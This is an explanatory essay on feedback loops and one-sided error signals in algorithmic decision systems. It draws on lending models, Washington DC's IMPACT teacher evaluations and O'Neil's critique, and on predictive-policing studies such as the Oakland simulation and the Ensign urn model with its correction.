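# Feedback loops and asymmetric feedback in deployed algorithmic systems

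## What a feedback loop is and where one can arise

Banks, employers, courts, hospitals and tax offices use statistical models to score or rank people, and then act on the scores. Such a system has a feedback loop when its decisions alter the data, people or outcomes on which its later decisions depend. For instance, a bank that lends only to applicants its model rates as safe learns how those applicants repaid but not how the others would have, and it builds its next model on that one-sided record. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil (2016) argued that many harmful models help produce the facts that appear to confirm them, and that the people who use them never learn how many good candidates they missed. Her argument combines feedback loops with undetected errors, but either can occur without the other.

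### One loan application from start to finish

Most systems that make decisions about individuals share a simple structure, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes in general terms. In the case of a loan, a person first decides to apply. The bank cannot directly see the traits that bear on repayment, such as reliability with money, so it relies on features, which are facts it can measure, such as a credit score or present debts. A model, here a formula fitted to the records of past borrowers, turns the features into a prediction, usually a probability that the applicant will repay. A decision rule then turns the prediction into a decision. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as approving the loan if the predicted probability is at least 0.9 and refusing it otherwise. If the bank approves the loan, it records months or years later whether the borrower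 repaid or defaulted. This recorded outcome is the label, which is what the model learns to predict. The bank then adds the new features and labels to its files and fits the model again, which is called retraining.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses θ for the real traits, x for the features, ŷ = f(x) for the prediction, d for the decision and y for the outcome. Both x and y are proxies for θ, and either can be inaccurate. For instance, a crime-risk model that uses arrests as its label will give wrong risk estimates for any group that the police arrest more readily for the same conduct.

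A person often decides how to act on a prediction. If the prediction doesn't change any decisions, it can't create feedback through them, even if it is biased. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should study predictions, decisions and outcomes together instead of judging a model by its accuracy alone. It mentions a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions about which employment programme would suit a jobseeker.

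### Five places where the decision can come back

So far the chain runs one way, from applicant to outcome, and engineers would call it an open loop. The loop closes when the decision affects an earlier part of the chain or the data for the next round. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the loops they found into five types, according to the part that the decision affects. The five types cover all the loops in those papers, though the reviewers expect that others could divide them more finely.

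A decision can change who applies later, which Pagan and colleagues call a sampling feedback loop. If a college admits one group at a lower rate this year, members of that group may decide that applying isn't worth the effort. Fewer of them then apply next year, and in the extreme case none do.

In an individual feedback loop, the decision changes the person's real traits. A news site that chooses articles to match a reader's predicted interests can shift the reader's political opinions, so on the next visit the site is predicting the interests of someone whose opinions have changed somewhat.

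Credit scores are the usual example of a feature feedback loop, in which the decision changes what the system measures. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, and the next lender sees the new score. The borrower's underlying ability to repay may not have changed. An applicant whom the bank refused has no chance to raise the score by repaying.

In an outcome feedback loop, the use of a model's prediction affects the event the model was supposed to predict, and the outcome then affects later predictions. Suppose the bank considers an applicant risky and grants the loan at a higher interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely. This becomes a loop only if the bank reuses the outcome, for example as a label in retraining. Otherwise, the bank has harmed the borrower, but the outcome does not affect the model's later predictions. Research on performative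 prediction, meaning prediction whose use changes the outcomes being predicted, covers shifts of this kind and those caused by the other loops.

Finally, the decision can determine which cases enter the training data. Pagan and colleagues call this the machine learning (ML) model feedback loop. A hiring model learns about the skills of the people the firm hired, and a credit model learns about the repayments of people who got credit. Retraining alone does not create this loop. If a bank added every applicant's features and outcome to the training data regardless of its decision, the model would still change over time, but its decisions would not affect how it changed.

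One lender can have all five loops at once. Its decisions may affect customers' finances, their credit scores, whether they repay, whose records it keeps and who applies. The loops need different repairs because they cause different problems. Changes in who applies or whose outcomes are recorded leave the lender with unrepresentative data. Changes to the features or the outcome make its measurements worse proxies for what it wants to know. When decisions change the person, the data may accurately reflect a disadvantage that earlier decisions created, and better measurement will not remove it.

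### Things that resemble a feedback loop

A bias can persist without a loop. For example, a credit score might understate the reliability of recent immigrants by the same amount every year because it ignores their records from abroad. The bank's decisions neither caused this omission nor maintain it. In a loop, the gap depends causally on the system's decisions, so the test is whether the gap would have developed differently if the system had decided differently. A gap that holds steady for ten years does not by itself show whether there is a loop, because a self-reinforcing loop, which preserves or enlarges the pattern that started it, can also produce a steady gap.

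Changes in the outside world can also make a model less accurate. In a financial crisis, for example, more borrowers default than a model fitted before the crisis would predict, regardless of what any single bank's model predicted about them. Pagan and colleagues distinguish such external shifts from those caused by the model's own use. Both can appear in a bank's records as a growing gap between predictions and outcomes, so telling them apart requires a comparison with people or places that the model's decisions did not affect.

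Gaming is one way a feedback loop can form. An applicant who knows a bank's scoring rule may open several credit lines to look like a better customer, with no change in ability to repay. Pagan and colleagues count this as a feedback loop, which they call "adversarial", because the applicant's reaction to the decision rule alters later inputs. They use the same term for a student who studies harder to meet a published admission standard, although that student really is better prepared. Many loops form without anyone acting strategically, as when a bank refuses an applicant, who then never generates a repayment record.

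*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes gaming from improvement by whether the link between features and repayment can change. When people improve, more of them have good features, but people with a given set of features are as likely to repay as before. When people game the score, that likelihood can change, because a score that used to indicate a safe borrower now also belongs to borrowers who merely learned how to obtain it. Pagan and colleagues complain that many published models blur this distinction by assuming that a decision changes people's qualifications when the modelers seem to mean that it changes only observable features.

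### "Positive" loops, and loops that settle down

Writers on feedback loops use "positive" and "negative" in conflicting ways. In control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, a positive loop amplifies the effect of an input and a negative loop dampens it. A thermostat is a negative loop because it cuts the heating when the room gets too warm. Neither word expresses approval, and engineers often prefer negative loops. In the conclusion of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil calls positive feedback loops the "angelic cousins" of the pernicious ones. She means any channel that brings back information for improving a model, such as asking teachers and students whether an evaluation makes sense to them. Control theorists would normally call a loop that corrects errors in this way negative. Other writers call a loop negative because they dislike its results; Pagan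 and colleagues found a survey that used the word for a loop that increases reoffending.

Amplification can also level off, because most real quantities have a ceiling or a floor. Positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, where effects stay strictly proportional to causes. In one of the simulations by Pagan and colleagues, a platform recommends an item to users whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation raises a user's interest and each omission lowers it. Two groups that start with average interests of 0.7 and 0.3 move towards opposite ends of the scale and remain there. The gap between them stops growing, but at a level that most people would consider worse than the starting point.

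A loop can reach such a state even when the groups start at about the same size. In a second simulation, users who do not get the recommendation leave the platform, and newcomers replace them in proportion to each group's current share. The less interested group falls from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps, and the new balance persists. Pagan and colleagues hesitate to call this loop positive or negative because there was no initial underrepresentation for it to amplify, but the label matters less to the people affected than the balance the system settles into.

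Some loops reduce a bias. Pagan and colleagues also simulated two groups with the same average interest, 0.5, where the platform's initial measurements understated one group's interest by 0.2. The platform updated its measurements as users responded, and after 50,000 steps the understatement had practically disappeared. This correction depended on the platform continuing to receive accurate information about the group whose interest it had understated. These are toy models with rules chosen by the researchers, so they cannot be used to estimate how often loops in deployed systems correct or worsen a bias. They do show that the existence of a loop does not determine which of the two will happen.

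### Errors that nobody hears about

That condition often fails in ordinary life too. Someone who trusts a dishonest stranger soon discovers the mistake, but someone who refuses to trust an honest one usually never does. The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested whether this explains why people think too badly of each other. In *Why So Cynical?* they showed participants short videos of other people and asked them to decide whether to trust each one in a game with money at stake. The participants underestimated how many would honour their trust, even when accurate estimates earned them a reward. Those who learned the truth about every person became less cynical than those who learned it only about the people they had trusted. This suggests that the missing information contributed to the cynicism, though a third group that received no information was also more cynical than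 the fully informed one.

An error signal is evidence available to an operator that a particular decision was wrong. Feedback is asymmetric when one kind of error produces such a signal and the opposite kind does not. For example, a bank can use its accounts to trace each loss to the loan that caused it, but not to identify rejected applicants who would have repaid.

Asymmetric feedback is a matter of missing information, and it and a feedback loop can each exist without the other. A bank that fitted its model once and never updated it would still learn which loans went bad but not which refusals were wrong, even if none of its decisions influenced a later one. Conversely, a lender that pushes some risky borrowers into default by charging them more may have a complete record of every loan and still retrain its model on outcomes it helped to cause.

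One common reason for the missing information is selective labels, which are labels that exist only for cases decided one way. In the lending process that Valdrighi and colleagues describe, the lender sees an applicant's features, computes a score, accepts applicants at or above a threshold, and observes repayment only for those it accepted. Similarly, a judge deciding bail knows every defendant's criminal history but can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only after releasing that person. Medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes. It arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test for a disease.

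*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes explicit a difference between the medical and banking examples. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, so the label exists and a later test could reveal it. A refused loan applicant has no such label, because without a loan the applicant could neither repay nor default. Whether the refusal was wrong depends on what would have happened if the bank had made the loan, and the bank cannot determine that from its own records.

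Selective labels lead to asymmetric feedback because an error without a label gives no signal. Feedback can also be asymmetric when the information exists but doesn't reach the organization that made the decision. A refused applicant may borrow the same sum elsewhere and repay it on time, but the label is then in another lender's records and doesn't reach the bank that refused the loan. A customer whom a service treats badly may leave without complaining. Better reporting channels can help in these cases, but getting a label that was never created would have required a different decision.

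Checking the model's accuracy on past cases does not solve this problem, because the test data lack outcomes for the same kinds of cases as the training data. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can be too high where they matter most, for example if the defendants whom judges kept in jail would not have reoffended. Retraining on the accepted cases may not help either. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that it can produce a model far from the one that complete data would give, even if the population never changes.

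A decision-maker can get some of the missing labels by exploration, which means deliberately deciding some cases at random or against the current prediction in order to learn. Another simulation by Pagan and colleagues shows how slowly predictions can improve without it. The simulated platform observed a user's response to an item only after recommending it. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group with higher measured interest but stayed poor for the other group for a long time. They eventually improved only because random noise in the measurements occasionally lifted a member of that group over the threshold for a recommendation. To learn sooner whether applicants its model rejects would repay, a bank would have to approve some of them, and some of those loans would go bad.

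## O'Neil's account and the Washington teacher scores

O'Neil taught mathematics at Barnard College, worked for a hedge fund during the 2008 financial crash and later became a data scientist. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, she uses the title phrase for models that combine opacity, scale and damage. A model is opaque if the people it scores can't see how it works or don't know it exists. It has scale if it can spread to very large numbers of people, and it does damage if it works against their interests. She applies these tests loosely, including some models that are still small because she expects them to grow, and some that hurt many people even though they help many others.

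O'Neil calls a feedback loop a "signature quality" of these models in a passage on risk scores for sentencing, and describes similar loops in hiring and policing, but a loop is not one of the three marks. A model can have all three without a loop. For example, a secret formula could overcharge millions of drivers for insurance even if its prices never affected the data it later used. A loop can also exist without secrecy or scale, as when a schoolteacher openly gives less help to the pupils she expects to fail, who may then fail as a result.

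### Three claims about feedback

O'Neil's account of why these models go uncorrected combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

One problem O'Neil describes is that the operator gets no error signal. She contrasts this with Amazon, which would soon see clicks fall if a faulty correlation led it to recommend lawn-care books to teenage girls. Her main example of a healthy model comes from baseball, where teams predict how players will perform and can check those predictions against twelve or thirteen games a day from April to October. The statistics are public and measure play directly. By contrast, employers who screen applicants by credit score never learn how many good workers they missed.

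Baseball has an advantage that O'Neil doesn't discuss. If a team wrongly drops a player and a rival signs him, the first team can see in the public statistics how he performs. Most employers and lenders have no such record of how the people they turned away did afterward.

Another claim is that the model helps create the facts that seem to confirm it. In O'Neil's example, people with poor credit scores have trouble finding work, and unemployment then lowers their scores further. To establish this, a researcher has to show that the decision changed what happened to the person afterwards, not just that the employer lacks information about rejected applicants.

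O'Neil also claims that operators mistake their own success for accuracy. A company that uses a model to find customers for expensive loans sees its revenue grow and concludes that the model works. Profit becomes "a stand-in, or proxy, for truth". School district officials benefit politically because they appear to be fixing a problem. By watching revenue, a company can detect mistakes that lose it money, but not mistakes that harm other people instead, and these people often have little power to object. O'Neil argues that the wealthy are more likely to deal with human beings, for instance in an interview at an elite law firm, while fast-food chains and poor school districts rely on cheap automated scoring. An operator with complete data could still have this problem, because it depends on what the operator wants to know.

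Schrag (2017), in *Review of Weapons of math destruction*, lists the absence of feedback loops among the features that make such models pernicious, whereas O'Neil complains of their presence. Schrag means a channel through which the model could improve, while O'Neil usually means a cycle of harm, so a model can lack the channel and still produce the cycle.

### How Washington scored its teachers

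The book opens with the public schools of Washington, D.C. In 2007 the city's new mayor hired Michelle Rhee to turn the schools around, and in 2009 she introduced a teacher evaluation system called IMPACT. Part of it was a value-added model, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to pupils' test results. The district hired a consultancy, Mathematica Policy Research, to develop the model.

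Such a model predicts each pupil's test score from the pupil's earlier results and other characteristics, and compares the prediction with the actual score. In simplified form, the value added by a teacher with n pupils is

V = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ),

where yᵢ is pupil i's actual score and ŷᵢ the predicted one. If a teacher's pupils do better than predicted on average, the model credits the teacher with the difference.

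Many other things affect that difference, including illness, trouble at home and luck on the day. Suppose they typically move a pupil's score 10 points above or below the prediction. The average for a class of 25 will then typically be off by about 2 points through chance, since 10/√25 = 2. If the real differences between teachers are about that large, chance will decide many of the rankings. O'Neil considers it statistically unsound to judge a teacher on 25 or 30 pupils. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that affects the whole class in the same direction.

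*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2013), by the education researchers Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff, describes how the district combined value added with other measures. Value added made up half the total score for teachers of reading and mathematics in grades 4 to 8, and classroom observations made up a quarter. The total ran from 100 to 400, before any deductions for matters such as poor attendance. The district immediately dismissed teachers who scored below 175. Those who scored 175 to 249 had one year to reach 250 or lose their jobs.

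At the end of the 2010–11 school year, the district dismissed 206 teachers for low evaluation scores. About 83 percent of the district's general-education teachers had no individual value-added score, because the necessary tests did not cover their grades or subjects. For most teachers, classroom observations made up three quarters of the evaluation score, and test results counted mainly through a smaller school-wide measure. O'Neil writes as though all 206 teachers were dismissed because of the value-added model, but her criticism of the statistics applies fully only to those who had individual value-added scores.

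One of them was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher. Her principal and her pupils' parents praised her work, but her value-added score was so low that it outweighed their reviews. Wysocki suspected someone had tampered with her pupils' previous test. Many of them came from an elementary school where 29 percent of pupils had scored at the advanced reading level, five times the district average, yet she found that many struggled with simple sentences. Newspaper investigations later found an unusually high number of erased and corrected answers at 41 schools in the district, including that one.

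Tampering with one year's tests can lower the next teacher's score. Suppose a pupil earned 50 points in fourth grade, but someone corrected the answer sheet and raised the result to 60. The model might then predict 62 for the following year, instead of about 52. If the pupil learned well and earned 55, the model would record a shortfall of 7 points instead of a gain of about 3. If the same thing happened to much of the class, the errors would not average out.

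Wysocki's explanation would make this a true feedback loop. Teachers whose jobs and bonuses depended on test results would have had a reason to alter them, and the altered results would then have distorted the evaluations of those pupils' next teachers. O'Neil says only that this is "conceivable". Dee and Wyckoff note that the most prominent allegations of cheating concerned the years before IMPACT. After its introduction, outside security firms found critical violations in at most a dozen classrooms a year. But Wysocki's pupils took the test in question during IMPACT's first year, so these facts don't settle her case.

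O'Neil calls the case a feedback loop for another reason. The district fired 206 teachers it had labelled bad, and their departure then appeared to prove that the system was removing bad teachers. This reasoning is circular, but the dismissals did not make anyone a worse teacher. Collins (2017), in *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, treats the teacher scores as a case of poor mathematics and discusses self-reinforcing loops separately. That separation fits this part of the evidence better.

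### Could the district learn whether it was right?

O'Neil argues that the district would never learn whether it had fired the right people. For an individual teacher, this is largely correct. After Wysocki left, Washington had no further results from her teaching. Within days, a school in an affluent northern Virginia district hired her, and her former principal was among those who vouched for her. The new job doesn't prove that her score was wrong, but her later work could have provided evidence about it, and that evidence never reached the model.

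The district knew about the favourable reviews, and it learned about the erasures. Jason Kamras, a district administrator, acknowledged that the numbers for her class might have been wrong but maintained that the district had treated her fairly. The district therefore had some error signal but judged it too weak to act on.

The district also changed far fewer ratings in IMPACT's second year than in its first. Dee and Wyckoff report that 85 of the 436 teachers initially rated "minimally effective" in the first year appealed successfully. In the second year, when Wysocki lost her job, all but 3 of the 303 teachers in the comparable group kept that rating. O'Neil's statement that nobody can appeal against such a model therefore describes the second year much better than the first.

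The district could also learn something about the policy's average effects. Dee and Wyckoff used a regression discontinuity design, comparing teachers just below and just above the 250-point cutoff. A teacher who scored 249 faced dismissal and one who scored 250 did not, although a one-point difference is almost no evidence that one taught better than the other. If their later careers differ sharply, the threat of dismissal is the likely cause.

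About 20 percent of teachers who scored just above the cutoff for a low rating left the district's schools by the following year. In IMPACT's second year, scoring just below the cutoff raised that figure by 11 percentage points. The threatened teachers who stayed scored 12.6 points higher the next year than they otherwise would have, or 0.27 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely teachers' scores are spread. New teachers typically gained 24 points over their first three years. The threat had no clear effect in the first year, but effects appeared after the district began dismissing teachers who received two low ratings in a row.

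Dee and Wyckoff also examined the line at 350 points, above which teachers could qualify for a permanent pay rise by repeating their performance. The next year's scores rose by 10.9 points, or 0.24 of a standard deviation. This result is less certain because the estimate became smaller and statistically insignificant when they included only teachers close to the line.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole IMPACT score was random, because teachers cannot raise a random score by working harder. Some of the improvement may have come from principals giving generous ratings to colleagues whose jobs were at risk. Fewer than a fifth of the teachers in the study had individual value-added scores, so it provides little evidence about those scores, which were the part of the system that O'Neil attacked.

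The results provide even less evidence about the teachers the district fired. Dee and Wyckoff wanted to study how other teachers responded to the threat of dismissal, so they left out those the district dismissed automatically. Their design therefore doesn't measure whether the 206 fired teachers were worse than their replacements.

The quality of the evidence is also disputed. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a US government service that reviews education research, concluded that the working paper did not meet its standards because it lacked information on missing teachers and on whether the groups were alike at the start. This judgement concerned the paper's reporting and did not establish that the effects were absent. The *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* published Dee and Wyckoff's article in 2015.

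A study by Melinda Adnot, Dee, Veronica Katz and Wyckoff comes closer to O'Neil's question. According to the Shanker Institute's *The IMPACT Of Teacher Turnover In DCPS*, they used records from 2009–10 to 2012–13 to compare departing teachers' evaluation scores with those of their replacements, and then examined the effect on pupils' achievement. James and Wyckoff also analysed the district in *Teacher Evaluation and Teacher Turnover* and found that turnover generally improved both teaching quality and achievement. Relatively few of the more effective teachers left, and those who did seldom cited the evaluation system as a reason. This is evidence against the fear that IMPACT drove large numbers of good teachers away.

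However, these studies identify good teachers by measured effectiveness. If a good teacher wrongly received a very low score and left, the departure would look like an improvement. Studies of pupil achievement avoid part of this problem by examining what happened to the pupils. But if they use the same kind of test as the value-added model, the same narrow teaching may look effective. Schrag objects that such measures equate high scores with a good education.

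The objection is weaker against Dee and Wyckoff's study. They measured success by the next year's IMPACT score, which depended mainly on classroom observations for most of the teachers they studied. The results held when they excluded teachers with individual value-added scores, but the observations were still part of the system under study. The research as a whole makes it plausible that IMPACT improved teaching on average, as the district defined good teaching, but it cannot show how many of the 206 dismissals were mistakes.

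### Would people do better?

Human decision-makers face the same missing information. Collins asks how a human lender would know about the good borrowers he rejected. He points out that before lenders and courts used models, people were refused loans, jobs and parole on somebody's whim, and those refusals could also damage their later records. Trust experiments by Fetchenhauer and Dunning support his point, because one-sided information was associated with undue cynicism even though no algorithm was involved.

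According to Collins, O'Neil answers that human decision-making can evolve, while a biased model stays the same until someone repairs it. Collins doubts that people adapt so well. He mentions workplace bias programmes that have no evidence of success, and notes that engineers can at least repair a model once they know it is faulty. The disagreement leaves out the feedback about errors that both kinds of correction require. If a manager and a model's engineers never hear about wrongly rejected applicants, they have no particular reason to change how applicants are chosen.

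O'Neil's point about scale is stronger, and Collins partly accepts it. When organizations judge people in different ways, someone misjudged by one can try another. Suppose three school districts each wrongly reject a fifth of good teachers, and their mistakes are independent. All three would then reject fewer than 1 good teacher in 100, compared with 1 in 5 if they used the same score. Human errors are not independent, because employers often share prejudices, but Wysocki did benefit from the variety, since the district that hired her did not fire teachers on the basis of test scores.

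Older teacher evaluations had the opposite weakness. According to Dee and Wyckoff, principals traditionally made superficial assessments and rated nearly everyone satisfactory. This protected good teachers from a mistaken score but kept pupils with teachers who should have improved or left. O'Neil concedes that human judgement often contains prejudice and self-interest. Schrag largely agrees with her criticism but thinks this concession understates how unreliable experts are. He doubts that research can settle the choice between people and algorithms in education, because the two sides don't agree on what counts as a good result.

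### What O'Neil proposes

Schrag quotes O'Neil's 2016 recommendation to forget about building tools to measure teachers' effectiveness "at least for the next decade or two", because the available data were too crude. The last chapter of *Weapons of Math Destruction* proposes regulation of models in general and an oath for data scientists similar to the one doctors take. O'Neil also wants independent audits, and founded an auditing company in the year the book came out.

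Another proposal is to leave out some data even if this makes predictions less accurate. O'Neil asks, for example, whether a model that predicts reoffending should use a person's job, social connections or credit score. Collins replies that banning one measure can lead organizations to use a worse substitute. He cites her own complaint that companies barred from using credit scores for some purposes turn to "e-scores", which are rougher imitations of them. Leaving out data may still be morally right, but the operator does not learn from it which earlier decisions were wrong.

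O'Neil's suggestion to ask the people a model scores is more useful for that purpose. Wysocki knew that her pupils' earlier results did not match how well they could read, and the district could have retested them. Ineffective teachers would also have complained, so the district would have had to check the complaints against evidence. It would also have had to explain the scores. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, spent months asking Kamras how the model worked, and he finally told her to wait for a technical report.

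In 2026, O'Neil discussed the teacher model again in the SuperDataScience Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, still describing it as little more than a random number generator. When a listener asked whether people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, she said she favours testing both, and that organizations should run the old and new methods side by side before switching. She thought Washington avoided such a comparison partly because officials could not agree on the best way to evaluate teachers.

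She also wants operators to monitor many measures at once, as a pilot does in a cockpit, because a single number is easy to manipulate. She wants auditors to publish their methods because, she said, some of her competitors will write whatever a client wants for a fee. She welcomed new laws in Illinois and Connecticut, and said that many such laws require audits and take effect in 2027. Her nonprofit now supplies data analysis for lawsuits. She said it is often hard to prove that a biased hiring system harmed a particular applicant, but with enough data an expert can show that it harmed a group.

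A side-by-side test would have shown Washington which teachers its model and its principals judged differently, but not who was right. To find out which judgement was correct, the district would have had to keep some low-scoring teachers and follow their pupils, using a measure of good teaching that did not come from the model.

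## How predictive policing generates its own data

Predictive policing is a clearer candidate for a feedback loop than the Washington teacher scores. A police department uses predictions based on past crime records to decide where officers patrol, and those officers then write some of the records used for the next prediction.

In a passage from *Weapons of Math Destruction* that TED republished, O'Neil bases her argument on minor "nuisance" crimes, many of which go unrecorded if no officer is there to see them. An officer sent to a district to prevent burglaries will have quiet hours, and may spend them stopping teenagers who are drinking in the street. If the department adds those stops to its model's data, the district appears to have more crime and gets more patrols, which then record more minor offences.

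This loop occurs only if patrols increase recorded crime and the department feeds the new records back into the model. Patrols might also lower recorded crime by preventing crime. Critics and defenders of the software disagree about both conditions.

### How the software ranks places

Much of the research concerns PredPol, an American company founded in 2012. By 2015 almost sixty US cities used its software, according to Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*. The software divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and ranks them for each shift by their predicted rate of crime,

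λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the square's long-run rate and the tᵢ are the times of earlier crimes recorded there. The formula comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes aftershocks more likely. Each recorded crime immediately raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed that depends on ω. Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary today then adds 0.02 expected crimes per day to the square, and about half as much a week later.

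PredPol's founders stressed that the formula uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and nothing about individuals. But it can only use recorded crimes. It gives a crime that an officer came across on patrol the same weight as one that a victim phoned in, provided the department has chosen to include that type of crime.

### The Oakland simulation

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) was the first well-known demonstration of the loop. Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of crime that did not come from the police, and chose drug use because people report it in a national health survey. They combined the survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's real demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two areas with mostly non-white,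 low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records for every day of 2011. Policing the squares it flagged would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly the same in both groups. The algorithm did not direct the policing that produced the records, so this experiment contains no feedback loop and shows only that the algorithm reproduces a bias in its data.

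In another experiment, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime in any square the algorithm flagged, and they added these extra crimes to the data the algorithm used on the following days. Over the simulated year, the algorithm predicted an increasing share of crime in the flagged squares, compared with the run without the extra crimes. The experiment shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but it does not test whether they do.

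PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it left drug crimes out of its predictions because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) analysed predictions that PredPol had made for police departments, and noted that the Oakland study had not used any such predictions.

Lum answered several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare the records with the survey, and she argued that the same problem arises with any records that cover some neighbourhoods better than others. Critics had also objected that people do not take drugs only at home. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. The experiment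 with extra finds, however, does not depend on where drug users live, because the extra finds would have made even perfectly representative records unrepresentative.

The case that predictive policing generates its own data is stronger than the case for how large the effect is. An officer patrolling a neighbourhood can easily find more people carrying drugs, but not many more burglaries, because victims usually report those themselves.

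### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) reduces the loop to a model simple enough for mathematical proof. A department has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day it decides where to send the officer by drawing a ball from an urn, red for A or black for B, and then puts the ball back. It adds another ball of the same colour only if the officer finds an incident. The share of red balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. The goal is for a district with 30 percent of the crime to get 30 percent of the patrols.

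The model makes an assumption that favors the police, which is that officers find crime in each district in proportion to how much there really is, so the distortion in the data comes entirely from where officers go.

Suppose the urn contains 60 red and 40 black balls, and an officer finds an incident on 10 percent of visits to either district. The expected number of red balls added per day is the chance of visiting A times the chance of finding an incident there, or 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. For black balls it is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. On average, then, new balls arrive in a ratio of 60 to 40, the same ratio as in the urn. The split does not tend towards even, although the districts have equal crime, because the department counts incidents without adjusting for the number of visits.

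The long-run split also depends on chance. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem to show that the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1, with parameters set by the starting numbers of balls. Starting from 60 and 40, the final share of red averages 60 percent and typically lands about 5 percentage points above or below that. Starting from 6 and 4, the average is the same but the typical deviation is about 15 points, because the first few finds matter more. A department with a long history of uneven patrols is therefore more likely to stay near its old split than one with a short history. If the department instead tossed a fair coin every day to choose which district to patrol, the split in its counts would approach the true split in crime.

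A small difference in crime has a more drastic effect. Let the officer find an incident on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, and start with equal numbers of balls. The expected additions are 0.050 red and 0.055 black, so 52.4 percent of new balls are black. That happens to be B's true share of the crime. But as the urn approaches this share, the officer visits B more often, and then about 54.8 percent of new balls are black. In general, if x is A's share of the urn, red and black balls arrive in the ratio

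xλ_A : (1 − x)λ_B,

where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. In this example, the ratio of black to red among the new balls is always 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn. The balance keeps moving towards B and can come to rest only when B gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1, whatever the starting numbers, as long as the urn has at least one ball of each colour. The department ends up ignoring a district with almost half of the crime.

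The theorem describes the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. If we ignore chance, an urn that started with 10 balls of each colour would need about 30,000 finds before black outnumbered red by two to one, because each new ball changes the mixture less as the urn fills up. Real systems can move faster because they discard old records, so the data stops growing and recent finds keep their influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using the drug-use estimates from Oakland, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the area with the most recorded incidents. The correct share for that area was 56.7 percent when it was paired with one other area and 61.0 percent when it was paired with another.

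### Correcting for where patrols went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that officers find, and more of them in the district that gets more patrols. When an officer finds an incident, the department draws a second ball from the urn and records the incident only if this ball's colour differs from the first's. An incident found in A is therefore recorded with a probability equal to B's share of the urn, and vice versa.

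In the example with 60 red and 40 black balls and equal crime, the expected additions become

red: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.024

black: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024.

If A's share of the balls is x, the expected additions are now x(1 − x)λ_A for A and x(1 − x)λ_B for B, where λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates. The factor x(1 − x) is the same for both, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the crime rates. If the rates are equal, the split drifts to even. If they are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B ends up with 52.4 percent of the patrols instead of all of them.

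The correction is slow and wastes data. To get from 60/40 to 55/45, the department has to count 50 finds in each district, which takes about 2,000 visits at these rates, and it discards about half of the officer's finds. At a split of 90/10, it would discard 82 percent. It could instead keep every find and weight each one inversely to the chance of a visit, as survey statisticians do. Either way, the department must keep visiting both districts, because no adjustment can replace data from a district that officers never visit.

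The correction also removes only the effect of the number of visits. Suppose the two districts have equal crime, but officers search people more readily in A, so they record an incident on 12 percent of visits in A and 8 percent in B. The corrected urn would settle at 60 percent A and 40 percent B, and the department would mistake its officers' behaviour for a difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail when recorded incidents do not follow the true crime rate.

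A department can apply the correction without access to the software's internal workings, because the correction only filters the input records. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs, each covering one year. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct shares. With the filter, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares.

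### Crimes that residents report

Departments also receive reports from residents, who can call about a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the urn model, such a call adds a ball for the caller's district regardless of where the officer went that day.

If finds and reports each count half in the 60/40 urn with equal crime, and reports arrive at a rate of 0.1 in both districts, the expected additions are 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08 red and 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.07 black. This ratio, about 53 to 47, is closer to even than the urn's, so the imbalance gradually fades. When the districts have equal crime and equal reporting, reports eventually remove the effect of history altogether.

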